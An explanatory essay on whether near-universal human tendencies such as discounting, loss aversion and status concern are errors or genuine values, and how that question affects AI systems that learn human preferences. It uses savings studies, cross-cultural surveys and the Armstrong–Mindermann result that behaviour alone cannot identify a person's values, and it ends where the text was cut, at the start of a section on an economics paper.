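# Are tendencies shared by nearly all humans errors or genuine values?

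## Why does a system that learns human values have to sort errors from values?

Nearly all the people whom psychologists and economists study prefer good things sooner rather than later, dislike risk and loss, and care how they stand relative to others. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether such shared tendencies are mistakes or part of what people want. The question now matters in practice because artificial intelligence researchers are trying to build systems that learn what people want by observing what they do. Such a system will act quite differently depending on whether its designers, knowingly or not, treated these tendencies as mistakes or as values.

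Saving is one example. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, surveyed employees of a large American food company about their 401(k) workplace retirement accounts and checked the answers against the company's records. The 195 people who answered thought, on average, that they should be saving 13.9 percent of their income, and one of them reported saving too much. Out of every 100 employees, 68 thought they saved too little, 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of the 24 had done so four months later.

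Suppose one of the other 21 has a software assistant that can see the person's accounts and act on them. Should it help its user save or spend?

Something close to this assistant exists. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) presents a version of ChatGPT that reads a user's bank and card accounts. In a sample conversation, the user asks for help to "save a little bit more". After going through about three months of spending, the chatbot proposes monthly caps of $450 on eating out and $300 on shopping, a 24-hour wait before any purchase over $75, and an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. It also sets a weekly target for groceries but does not class them as "bad spending", so it has already sorted the user's habits into ones to rein in and ones to leave more or less alone. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced that the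 company's agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, can now pay for things, with a security check on every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan for now, and that the company expects to give its agents more control over time.

The same user, who meant both requests, can therefore get advice to wait overnight before buying a $90 jacket and then buy it with a fingerprint a few minutes later.

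### Planners and reward functions

Three terms from machine learning help describe this user. A *reward function* (*R*) gives a number for how good each state or action is for the person. A *policy* (*π*) specifies what the person would do in every situation. The *planner* (*p*) is the process, rational or flawed, that turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this as *p*(*R*) = *π* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What the person cares about belongs in *R*, while their good sense and their biases both belong in *p*. An observer sees only the person's behaviour, not *R* or *p*.

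In a toy example, spending this month's spare money brings 10 units of good at once, and saving it brings 15 units later. A planner that picks the larger number saves. A planner with *present bias*, which halves any benefit that is not immediate, compares 10 with 7.5 on payday and spends. If asked that same day about next month's money, it halves both benefits because both lie in the future, so it compares 5 with 7.5 and plans to save. But when next month arrives, it compares 10 with 7.5 again and spends.

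A second saver behaves identically for another reason. For this one spending is worth 10, saving is worth 7.5, and the planner has no bias at all, but there is a small pleasure, worth 1 unit, in making good resolutions. This person also resolves to save every month, also spends every month, and is making no mistake. The first saver would be better off with an assistant that moved the money out of reach before payday. The second would be worse off, and would have every reason to switch it off. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can never single out the right pair of planner and reward function.)

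*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It requires an assumption about the planner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the usual assumption is that the human is approximately optimal, which fails for a person who is still learning the task. A *value learner* is any system that infers what people want from evidence about them, by IRL or other means, and then acts on it.

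People's choices sometimes clearly differ from what they value. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from whichever tray the child does *not* point at. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point at the five. An observer who relied only on the pointing would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. Adults don't conclude this because they already know a good deal about what children want and how they make mistakes. There is much less agreement about what adults want from their retirement accounts and which of their choices are mistakes.

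The same two places to put a tendency, in the reward function or in the planner, are open for all the tendencies in dispute:

- *Discounting* is giving a benefit less weight because it comes later, as when someone takes $100 today over $110 next month.
- *Attitudes to risk and loss* show when someone turns down a coin flip that would win $110 or lose $100.
- *Status concern* shows when someone is happy with a raise until a colleague gets a bigger one.

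These people may really mind waiting, losing and falling behind. Or they may want something else, such as a comfortable life, and the way they make decisions may repeatedly make it harder to get.

### Why copying people does not avoid the question

A designer might hope to avoid sorting errors from values by building a system that predicts what a person would do and does the same. The prediction part is going fairly well. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) comments on Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models researchers had built for each task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that, of fourteen models trained on the same data, one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match a rebuilt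 version of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. The models' scores were similar on familiar kinds of experiment, where they seemed to be near a ceiling, but were more varied and considerably worse on new kinds. Researchers are therefore close to a full record of how people would act in standard laboratory tasks, but still some way from one for ordinary life.

These models contain only *π*, without dividing it into *p* and *R*. Pirolli complains that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, and Oh and Gobet say much the same of their own models, which don't explain how a choice comes about. This is disappointing for a psychologist, but worse for the designer of an assistant, because a system that copied the saver would spend the money on payday. A more accurate copy would only match the timing of the user's own spending more closely.

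Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in an essay on inferring goals from behaviour that a perfectly accurate model of a person gets a designer "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Anyone who wants a system that does *better* than people has to specify which parts of human behaviour it should discard and which it should keep. Christiano therefore considers the model of human mistakes "the main affair", whereas researchers tend to treat it as a correction to add after inferring goals.

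Christiano grants the system unlimited data and computing power to show that the difficulty does not come from a shortage of either. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the system has the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

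The table records what the saver does on payday and what the saver answers when a friend asks about retirement. It also records the saver's answers after a month of financial counselling and after a bottle of wine. It holds every answer the saver would ever give to the question "what do you really want?", and these answers differ. Nothing in the table marks some entries as the saver's considered view and others as lapses, so whoever reads it has to supply that distinction.

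Engineers usually improve a machine learning model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Christiano observes that this works as long as the goal is to emulate people, but that it doesn't help separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He doubts that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Asking what the brain is "for" doesn't help either, because the likeliest principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what anyone is hoping to learn. He allows that the question might turn out to be poorly defined even once cognitive science is mature.

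He concedes that in a narrow enough domain people behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of their mistakes is good enough. A system could learn to drive from A to B this way, but probably not to design a city. Saving is a very wide domain, even though it looks like a matter of choosing one number a month, because how much to save depends on what a person wants from the next forty years.

One natural reply is that the assistant should do what its user says, but people's statements about their own saving are hard to interpret. Most of the employees whom Choi and colleagues surveyed said that they saved too little, and the records partly support them: they contributed 5.8 percent of income, against 9.0 percent among those who thought their saving was about right. Yet the researchers warn that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little. Later regret is also hard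 to interpret. *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* (Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan, 2026) found that about half of people aged 60 to 74 regretted not having saved more, but the regret was associated mainly with economic shocks, and signs of procrastination explained little or none of it. Some of these people may have saved sensibly given what they knew, and then had bad luck. If so, an assistant that treated their regret as proof of error would push their children to save more than suits them.

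The second reply is that the assistant should stay neutral and leave the choice to its user. Choi and colleagues also studied three companies that began enrolling employees in the retirement plan automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Participation among employees six months into the job rose from between 26 and 43 percent to between 86 and 96 percent. The new employees probably did not care twice as much about old age as the previous ones. The researchers conclude that it is difficult to present options neutrally. An assistant's designer faces the same difficulty. A user asked for approval at the checkout, when the jacket is most tempting, will often give a different answer than when asked to approve the whole week's budget on Sunday evening, in a mood for resolutions.

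Some researchers openly sort errors from values. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes to reinterpret those judgements where they look biased. The paper concedes a risk of paternalism, and asks what it could mean to recover a "true" preference that differs from the one a person expressed. It defends the method as intervening only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because an experiment can show a pattern in people's choices, but calling that pattern *less rational* requires a standard of rationality that the data do not supply.

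### Three verdicts on a tendency

The question of whether a tendency shared by nearly all humans is an error or a genuine value has three possible answers, one more than its wording suggests. Each requires a system that learns human values to act differently.

The system may judge that the tendency is **an error to correct**. An error is a choice that serves the chooser's own aims worse than another available choice. The clearest examples are choices that would be errors under almost any aims. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian studied employees whose employer matched their retirement contributions up to a threshold, and who could withdraw from the plan without penalty. However impatient these employees were, they could contribute, collect the employer's money and take it out. Half of them still contributed less than the threshold, and gave up an average of 1.3 percent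 of their annual pay. Telling them what they were losing did not raise their contributions. The figures do not rule out that these employees disliked the paperwork more than they valued the money, though few would find that explanation convincing. The researchers note that cases this clear are unusual, and that it is typically hard to tell whether a household is saving the right amount.

The system may instead treat the tendency as **a value to serve**, something the person wants for its own sake. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans, who imagines someone who has promised to clean the house and then gets a last-minute invitation to a party. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" If it is the value, a good assistant finds the address and books the taxi. The strength of an urge does not determine whether it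 is a value. Sotala gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. He cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, so a person can crave something that gives little pleasure. His preliminary guess is that the values worth learning are the ones that involve liking.

The remaining possibility is that the tendency is **a genuine value that should nevertheless not count**. A user with no present bias might save hard to own a better car than the neighbour's, and still want this after thinking it over. There is no error to correct. But an assistant that serves the whole street cannot put every household ahead of the one next door, and its designers might decide to give the wish no weight. Their reason would concern fairness, or the waste of everyone spending to stay level, and they could not find it by studying how the user makes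 decisions.

Correcting an error helps the person who made it, who may be grateful afterwards, whereas refusing to count a value overrules someone for the sake of other people. Designers may be tempted to call an awkward value a bias because that avoids a moral argument, but it would be false to tell the person who holds it that they were merely confused.

A single tendency can also mix errors with genuine values, even in one person. When a user never saves as planned, part of the shortfall may come from impulse buying that the user regrets by the next morning, part from dinners with friends that the user would defend, and part from payments on a car meant to impress the neighbour. All three appear on the bank statement as money that did not go into savings.

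## How widely are these tendencies shared, and does it matter that they are?

Even when nearly everyone shares a tendency, that is weaker evidence of what people value than it seems. If one employee in a hundred spent the retirement money on payday, an assistant's designer would probably suspect a mistake, but if nearly everyone leaned that way, the designer might conclude that this is what people want. That conclusion requires that the tendency be as common as people suppose and that being common be evidence of being a value. The evidence that these tendencies are common is good for discounting and much weaker for loss aversion.

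### The cross-country evidence

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of discounting among 13,629 people in 61 countries. American participants first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still preferred the $500, $750. Those who chose to wait were instead offered $510 in a year and then $505. In other countries, the researchers scaled the sums to local incomes. After further questions about larger sums and about payments, each person got a score from 0 (always waits for gains and pays early) to 19 (always takes gains at once and pays late).

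Discounting appeared in every country. The average score was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20 percent of the variation, and the rest was between people in the same country. A Japanese participant one standard deviation above Japan's average scored about 11, almost the same as an Argentine participant one standard deviation below Argentina's.

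The choices were hypothetical, and preferring money now is not quite the same as preferring good things sooner. Someone who expects prices to double within the year would be foolish to wait for an extra 10 percent, however patient they are. Scores were higher where inflation was high, and Ruggeri and colleagues call such choices rational in bad financial conditions. They also describe discounting as "globalizable (though not universal)", since a pattern can appear in every country without appearing in every person. To test for present bias, for example, they checked whether people who took $500 now over $550 in a year would still take the smaller sum if both dates were a year later. Only a minority switched to waiting.

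*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) had a better sample, with 80,000 people in 76 countries selected to represent each country's population. Interviewers asked them to assume that prices would not rise, then offered five choices between a sum today and a larger sum in 12 months. After each answer, the later sum was raised or lowered to narrow down the point at which the respondent valued the two equally. A similar series set a sure payment against an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. Here too, most of the variation was within countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience and 9.0 percent of the variation in willingness to take risks. Still, on average, people in the United States, Canada and Australia were 0.73 standard deviations more patient than the world as a whole, while South Americans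 were 0.21 less patient. People in sub-Saharan Africa were on average the most willing to take risks.

These figures measure patience relative to the world average, so they don't show that impatience is universal. Falk and colleagues rescaled every measure to set that average to zero. A score of 0.73 means that a group is more patient than average, and it would mean the same if nobody discounted the future at all.

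*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* reports a lottery task in which people in every country's sample gambled less often as the odds worsened, though the size of the drop varied. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the societies that supply most participants in psychology experiments.) People chose between one point for certain and some chance of ten points. When the ten points were also certain, people took them 94 percent of the time. They took the gamble 79 percent of the time when the chance was 75 percent, and 72 percent of the time when it was even. At a one-in-four chance they took it only 53 percent of the time, although it was still worth 2.5 points on average. Small-scale farmers among the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania were exceptions to risk aversion, preferring the risk when offered gambles for money.

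Much of what economists believe about attitudes to risk goes back to *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. The original evidence came from students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and no more than 141 people answered any one question. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and changed little except the currency. For 16 of the 17, the combined result matched the original. In individual countries, the results matched on 69 to 94 percent of the questions, and about three-quarters of the effects were smaller than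 in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91 percent of the choices, but only 47 percent required it, because the older *expected utility theory*, on which people weight the value of each outcome by its true probability, explained the others equally well.

Loss aversion has the weakest claim to be universal. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured it with real incentives in three representative surveys of the United States, covering 3,000 people. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90 percent of participants were loss averse, and experts predicted much the same for these surveys. Instead, about half of the population was *loss tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. By contrast, *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with business owners and managers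 in a competitive industry, 74 percent of whom gave losses more weight than equal gains. For 30 percent of them, the weight was more than three times as great. The share of people who are loss averse therefore seems to depend heavily on who is asked and how.

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields. They conclude that the desire for status operates in both sexes, at all ages and in every culture studied, but concede that little of the research compares cultures. The widest survey they cite found, across 123 countries, that people who felt respected reported greater well-being. In another study, people in five countries gave up money to win applause, though the amount varied by country.

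Anderson and colleagues define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is narrower than what economists usually mean by status concern. A person can enjoy being respected without minding a colleague's raise. The review's cross-cultural evidence on whether people are happier when they out-earn those around them comes from the United States, Denmark and England, which are not representative of humanity.

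### The Hadza experiment

The best-known counterexample concerns the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value things more because they own them. Economists usually explain it by loss aversion, since parting with a possession feels like a loss. In a classic experiment, people received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other, but about 90 percent kept what they had.

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested for the effect in 91 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, and later did the same with a lighter. Chance decided which item each person got, so about half should have received the one they liked less and, if owning it made no difference, swapped it. Hadza in remote camps swapped 53 percent of the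 time, but those living near the village of Mangola, where tourists visit and buy bows and arrows, swapped only 25 percent of the time.

The two groups share their ancestry and most of their culture, so the difference presumably comes from something about contact with the outside world. Apicella and colleagues stress that they cannot tell what it was. In an interview with the Yale Daily News, Apicella said the effect might be part of everyone's evolved psychology but suppressed in the remote camps by egalitarian norms, under which anyone with two knives can expect to be asked for one. If so, the Hadza in those camps have the tendency but have learned not to act on it. Experienced sports card traders don't show the endowment effect either, apparently because they unlearned it by trading. Exposure to markets therefore goes with less of the effect among card traders and more of it among the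 Hadza, so markets probably don't affect everyone in the same way.

On this evidence, the preference for sooner rewards is the most clearly shared of these tendencies, since it runs in the same direction in nearly everyone studied. Risk aversion comes fairly close. Loss aversion and present bias are common, but many people don't show them. Concern for status may well be universal, but nobody has compared enough cultures to be confident. The strength of all these tendencies varies so much from person to person that there is no single human discount rate for a system to learn or correct.

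### Why averaging over many people does not remove a shared error

If a tendency is both universal and an error, a designer might hope to average it out by having the system learn from many people, as a pollster does with odd answers.

Take a value learner that is trying to find out what fraction of income people would save if they served their own aims perfectly. It observes 1,000 people. Each person's saving falls short of the right figure by a common error *b* = 0.05, which is the same for everyone. Each person also has an individual error *u*, which is independent of other people's, averages zero over the population and has a standard deviation of 0.10. In other words, everyone saves five percentage points too little for a reason they all share, and then misses by another ten points or so in either direction for reasons of their own. The average error is

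*b* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀₀) / 1000

The individual errors largely cancel. The standard deviation of their average is 0.10 / √1000, or about 0.003. The common error appears in full in every person's figure, so averaging leaves it at 0.05.

With a single person, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.112. With 16 people it falls to 0.056, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.050. Going from 16 people to 1,000 therefore reduces the error by only about 0.006, and adding another billion would reduce it by practically nothing. Based on the scatter in the data from 1,000 people, the system would report a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points, but its estimate would be off by 5. It couldn't detect this error from the data, because a population that made no shared mistake and wanted to save five points less would produce exactly the same data.

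Differences between countries in the strength of a tendency don't by themselves show how much of it is error. Suppose the common shortfall in saving is 0.05 in one country and 0.09 in another, and that people in both have the same aims. The system can learn that the gap is 0.04. But shortfalls of 0 and 0.04 would produce the same gap, and so would −0.04 and 0, in which case people in the first country save too much. The system therefore can't tell which level of saving matches people's aims. Data from the global preference survey don't help, because they place countries only relative to one another.

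Agreement between people is good evidence when their mistakes are independent. If they all make a mistake because they have the same kind of brain, then on that point a thousand of them are worth little more than one. (The same goes for agreement between algorithms that rest on the same assumption.)

### Does universality favour "value"?

The pooling example shows only that a universal tendency can be an error. Universality might still count in favour of treating a tendency as a value, and some respectable arguments support that view.

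One argument against treating widely shared tendencies as errors comes from the philosophy of language. Donald Davidson and others argued that interpreting people requires a *principle of charity*. An interpreter has to assume that people's beliefs are mostly true and their wants mostly intelligible, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't work out what their words or actions mean. So a theory that implies nearly every human gets nearly every choice about time wrong is probably a misreading of those humans. This gives a designer some reason not to class every trace of impatience as a defect.

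This argument has less force against a designer who thinks that people are mostly sensible and save a bit too little. People who make that one mistake also make thousands of reasonable decisions, so we can still understand their behavior. It also isn't always charitable to describe someone as making no errors. The three-year-olds who point at the five treats are confused, and it would not be kind to say that they rationally prefer fewer.

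A second argument is based on the limits of human minds. Cognitive scientists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a way of deciding *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and computing power. Everyone has roughly the same limits, so everyone might well settle on the same shortcuts. Suppose working out which of two offers is better takes 2 units of effort, and the better offer is worth only 1 unit more. Then a rule such as "take the one in front of you" serves the person better than careful thought, and it seems harsh to call the rule a mistake.

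But this doesn't mean the person *values* the rule. An assistant that can compare the offers without effort should find the better one and collect the extra unit for its user, who used the rule only to save effort. In the terms of the first section, the shortcut belongs in the planner, not the reward function. Resource-rationality is a good reason not to think people stupid for using shortcuts, but it does little to justify copying them in a machine with different limits.

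The third argument is similar but appeals to the environment. The Hadza do not store food, and they divide what comes into camp almost evenly, which Apicella and colleagues liken to a tax of nearly 100 percent. A forager who saved food for next month would mostly be saving it for other people, so a habit of enjoying good things now would serve a person's aims well. Humans lived by foraging for over 99 percent of their history, and the habit might be universal because it used to serve people's aims. But the same habit may now cost an employee money if their company matches pension contributions. Conditions also vary within the modern world, as the high discounting in countries with high inflation suggests. A tendency can therefore be an error in one place and sensible in another, even among people who all want the same things.

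### Illusions and natural selection

The standard example of a shared mistake is a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. Nearly everyone sees one line as longer, and they still see it that way after measuring the lines and accepting that they are equal. No one concludes from this agreement that the lines must be unequal, or that people have a deep wish to see them as unequal.

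This is enough to show that a tendency can be shared by everyone and still be a mistake. It is much harder to tell whether discounting is a mistake like the illusion, because no measurement shows how much next year ought to matter to someone. The nearest substitute is probably what people think of their own discounting once they understand it, and finding that out requires a different kind of evidence.

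People also argue from evolution to the opposite conclusion. Natural selection is often the best explanation of a universal trait, and it favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not they help people get what they want. Someone who is miserable all their life from worrying about rank, but leaves a dozen grandchildren, has succeeded in evolutionary terms. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine a general form of this argument. They illustrate it with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that natural selection shaped our values but does not track which values are correct,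 so we are not justified in holding them.

If the argument works, it removes one reason for trusting a universal tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency is an error. Natural selection presumably also gave people their love for their children and their dislike of pain, which hardly anyone would want an assistant to correct. Because the argument applies equally to impatience and to parental love, it can't help a designer decide which to keep. Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that the versions targeting all values at once are arguably the least plausible.

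They also describe a way to avoid debunking, which is to hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as facts about etiquette do. Nobody thinks table manners are mistaken because history could have produced different ones. What a particular person wants seems at least as safe from debunking. A wish for a nicer house, unlike a belief about trees, is neither true nor false, so learning where it came from doesn't refute it. The person may or may not still want the house after learning this, and for a system meant to serve what people want, that reaction matters more than the evolutionary history.

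### What is lost when nobody lacks the tendency

Adults can see the three-year-olds' mistake partly because adults don't make it. If everyone kept pointing at the five treats until old age, psychologists would have nobody to compare them with, and might well describe the mistake as a human preference for fewer treats.

People who lack a tendency can help us judge whether it is an error or a value. Researchers can check how well they do by their own standards. Those who used to have the tendency can also compare life with and without it from experience. For example, a card trader who once clung to every card and now swaps freely could make this comparison. The existence of people without the tendency also shows that a recognisably human life is possible without it.

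The Hadza case shows that none of this is decisive. The people near Mangola may have come to care more about their possessions, which would be a change in what they value. Or they may have become wary of anyone who offers a trade. Nicholas Christakis, one of the researchers, suggested to the Yale Daily News that trading in markets can make people suspect that a buyer is trying to underpay them. Because the packets of biscuits were handed out at random, that suspicion would be misplaced, and keeping the packet would sometimes be a mistake. Both explanations fit the 25 percent figure. Researchers with two groups to compare can still test such explanations, for instance by finding out whether people refuse to swap even when they trust the person offering.

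Discounting gives researchers much less to work with, since no country in the surveys is free of it. They can only compare people who discount a lot with people who discount a little. Falk and colleagues found that patient people are more likely to save and tend to have more education. These findings don't establish that impatience is a mistake, because we would expect people who care more about being 60 to have more money at that age. Someone who cares less about it, and had more fun at 30, has not obviously made an error. In the same data, people who are willing to take risks are more likely both to be self-employed and to smoke, so it isn't clear which outcomes should count as doing well.

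The people who design a value learner and check its advice share its users' tendencies. If they all also discount the future, a system that has learned to give next year too little weight will seem to them to be working properly.

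## Can behaviour alone show whether a tendency is an error?

A record of a person's behaviour, however long, cannot by itself show whether one of their tendencies is a mistake or something they want. Two economists published a proof of one version of this claim in 2008, and two machine learning researchers proved another about a decade later. Both proofs are short, and parts of them are close to trivial. How much an observer must assume to tell whether a tendency is a mistake matters more in practice. One modest assumption is enough for some mistakes, but the assumption needed for impatience comes very close to assuming the answer.

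### Two readings of the same choices

Suppose a person chooses 100 today over 110 tomorrow, but chooses 110 in 31 days over 100 in 30 days. The choice reverses even though the only difference is that both dates are 30 days later.

On Reading A, the person has no special taste for getting things immediately, and the planner has present bias. The planner multiplies the value of anything delayed by 0.8 (economists call this factor β), and by a further 0.99 for each day of delay (the daily δ). A payment of *x* in *t* days therefore counts as *x* if *t* is zero, and as 0.8 × 0.99^*t* × *x* otherwise.

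On Reading B, the planner is rational and only discounts rewards by the same 1 percent a day. The reward function gives a payment 1.25 times its usual value if it arrives at the moment the person chooses it, because getting money on the spot brings a separate pleasure that a payment arranged a month ahead doesn't.

| Payment | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 today | 100.0 | 125.0 |
| 110 tomorrow | 87.1 | 108.9 |
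| 100 in 30 days | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| 110 in 31 days | 64.4 | 80.6 |

Both readings predict both choices. In fact every figure under Reading B is 1.25 times the figure under Reading A, because 1.25 is 1/0.8. The two readings therefore rank *any* list of dated payments in the same order, and asking the person a thousand more questions of this kind would not help. (One percent a day is much too steep to be realistic, but it is the same in both readings.)

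Suppose an assistant can accept or decline the 100 on the person's behalf. If Reading A is right, 110 tomorrow is worth 108.9 today by the person's own aims, so accepting the 100 would leave them 8.9 worse off and the assistant should wait. If Reading B is right, waiting would leave them 16.1 worse off, and the assistant should take the money.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Like Christiano, Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer who knows the person's complete policy *π* and so can learn nothing more by watching. The observer also knows which situations can arise, which actions are possible in each, and what those actions are likely to lead to. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*, and the observer must pick out the right compatible pair.

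Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs *π*. Then *p*(*R*) = *π* for every *R*, so the person who takes 100 today might want money, poverty or anything else.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing *π* will do so under some reward function. An observer who assumes an unbiased planner will infer a taste for immediacy, while one who assumes present bias will infer a plain liking for money. No choice will contradict either observer's assumption, as long as the planner they assumed could have produced it.

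How badly could an assistant do by acting on the wrong reward function? Write *V*(*σ*, *R*) for what the assistant's own policy *σ* achieves when *R* is the standard, and *V*\*(*R*) for the most that any policy could achieve. The *regret* is the shortfall:

Reg(*σ*, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*σ*, *R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on this from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For every policy *σ*,

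max over *R* of Reg(*σ*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *σ*′ and *R* of Reg(*σ*′, *R*)

Whatever the assistant does, its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible outcome) on some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have on any reward function. To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst possible outcomes, and the negative of that function. Whatever the assistant gains on one, it loses on the other, so its two regrets add up to that gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Observation can't rule out either function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

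This is the worst case for an observer who assumes nothing. Someone designing an assistant can rule out absurd readings, such as that the user wants to be ruined, but Readings A and B remain. An assistant that has to choose between them risks a loss of 8.9 or of 16.1, and it has no option that avoids both.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they manage well enough by favouring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this habit does not rule out a planner that ignores its input and happens to output everything a human would ever do, even though such a planner looks contrived.

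They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. They then describe three *degenerate* pairs, so called because no one would accept them as an account of a person:

- **An indifferent planner with an empty reward function.** The person wants nothing at all, and takes the 100 the way a knee jerks. Nothing the assistant does could be better or worse for them.
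- **A greedy planner with a reward for acting exactly as one acts.** Whatever the person would do in a situation scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the higher score. This person has never made a mistake.
- **The greedy pair with both signs reversed.** Whatever the person would do scores −1, everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the *lowest* score. Every choice this person ever made was the wrong one.

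Every human tendency is a value under one of these pairs and an error under another, and both pairs fit the behaviour perfectly.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. A short program can take the simplest compatible pair and run its planner on its reward function, which yields *π*. A few more instructions then package *π* as any of the degenerate pairs. If those extra instructions have length *c*, no degenerate pair is more than *c* longer than the simplest compatible pair. *c* is tiny, roughly the length of a loop and a comparison, whereas *π* describes everything a human being might do.

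Some obvious fixes don't avoid this result. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which needs hardly more time than *π* itself. Armstrong and Mindermann need an extra assumption about how planners read their input to show the same for the other two pairs. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because one half of each degenerate pair has almost no complexity. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures that treat some situations in one degenerate way and the rest in another.

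For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with a reward function *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. If (*p*, *R*) fits the person, then so does the *reversed pair* (−*p*, −*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing Reading A gives a person who wants as little money as possible and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it. An assistant that acted on this reading would give the person's savings away. The reversed pair is only about two minus signs longer than the original, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

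Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. They need this condition because, in a sufficiently odd language, the right pair could be written as a single character. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the *reasonable* pair, the one that matches human judgements about who is being rational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three informal arguments. First, a reasonable pair would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between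 people and within one person, sometimes depending only on the order of the questions. Third, thinkers have looked for a simple recipe for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Those pairs have to contain the human policy *π*, which is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest program that generates *π* first writes down a person's aims and habits of thought, then applies the habits to the aims. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. Nobody has found such a program, which is weak evidence against this possibility, much as physicists' failure so far to find a final theory is weak evidence that no simple one exists.

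This dispute matters a good deal for whether a machine could discover human values from scratch, but much less for shared tendencies. Reading A and Reading B each need one unusual number, 0.8 and 1.25 respectively, so they are about equally simple, and neither is degenerate. Even with a perfect measure of simplicity, the assistant would probably still not know whether to take the 100.

### An earlier result from economics

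Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann put no limit on how irrational people can be, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people are perfectly rational, so they choose whatever on a menu will make them happiest. They then ask whether people's choices show which *menus* are good for them.

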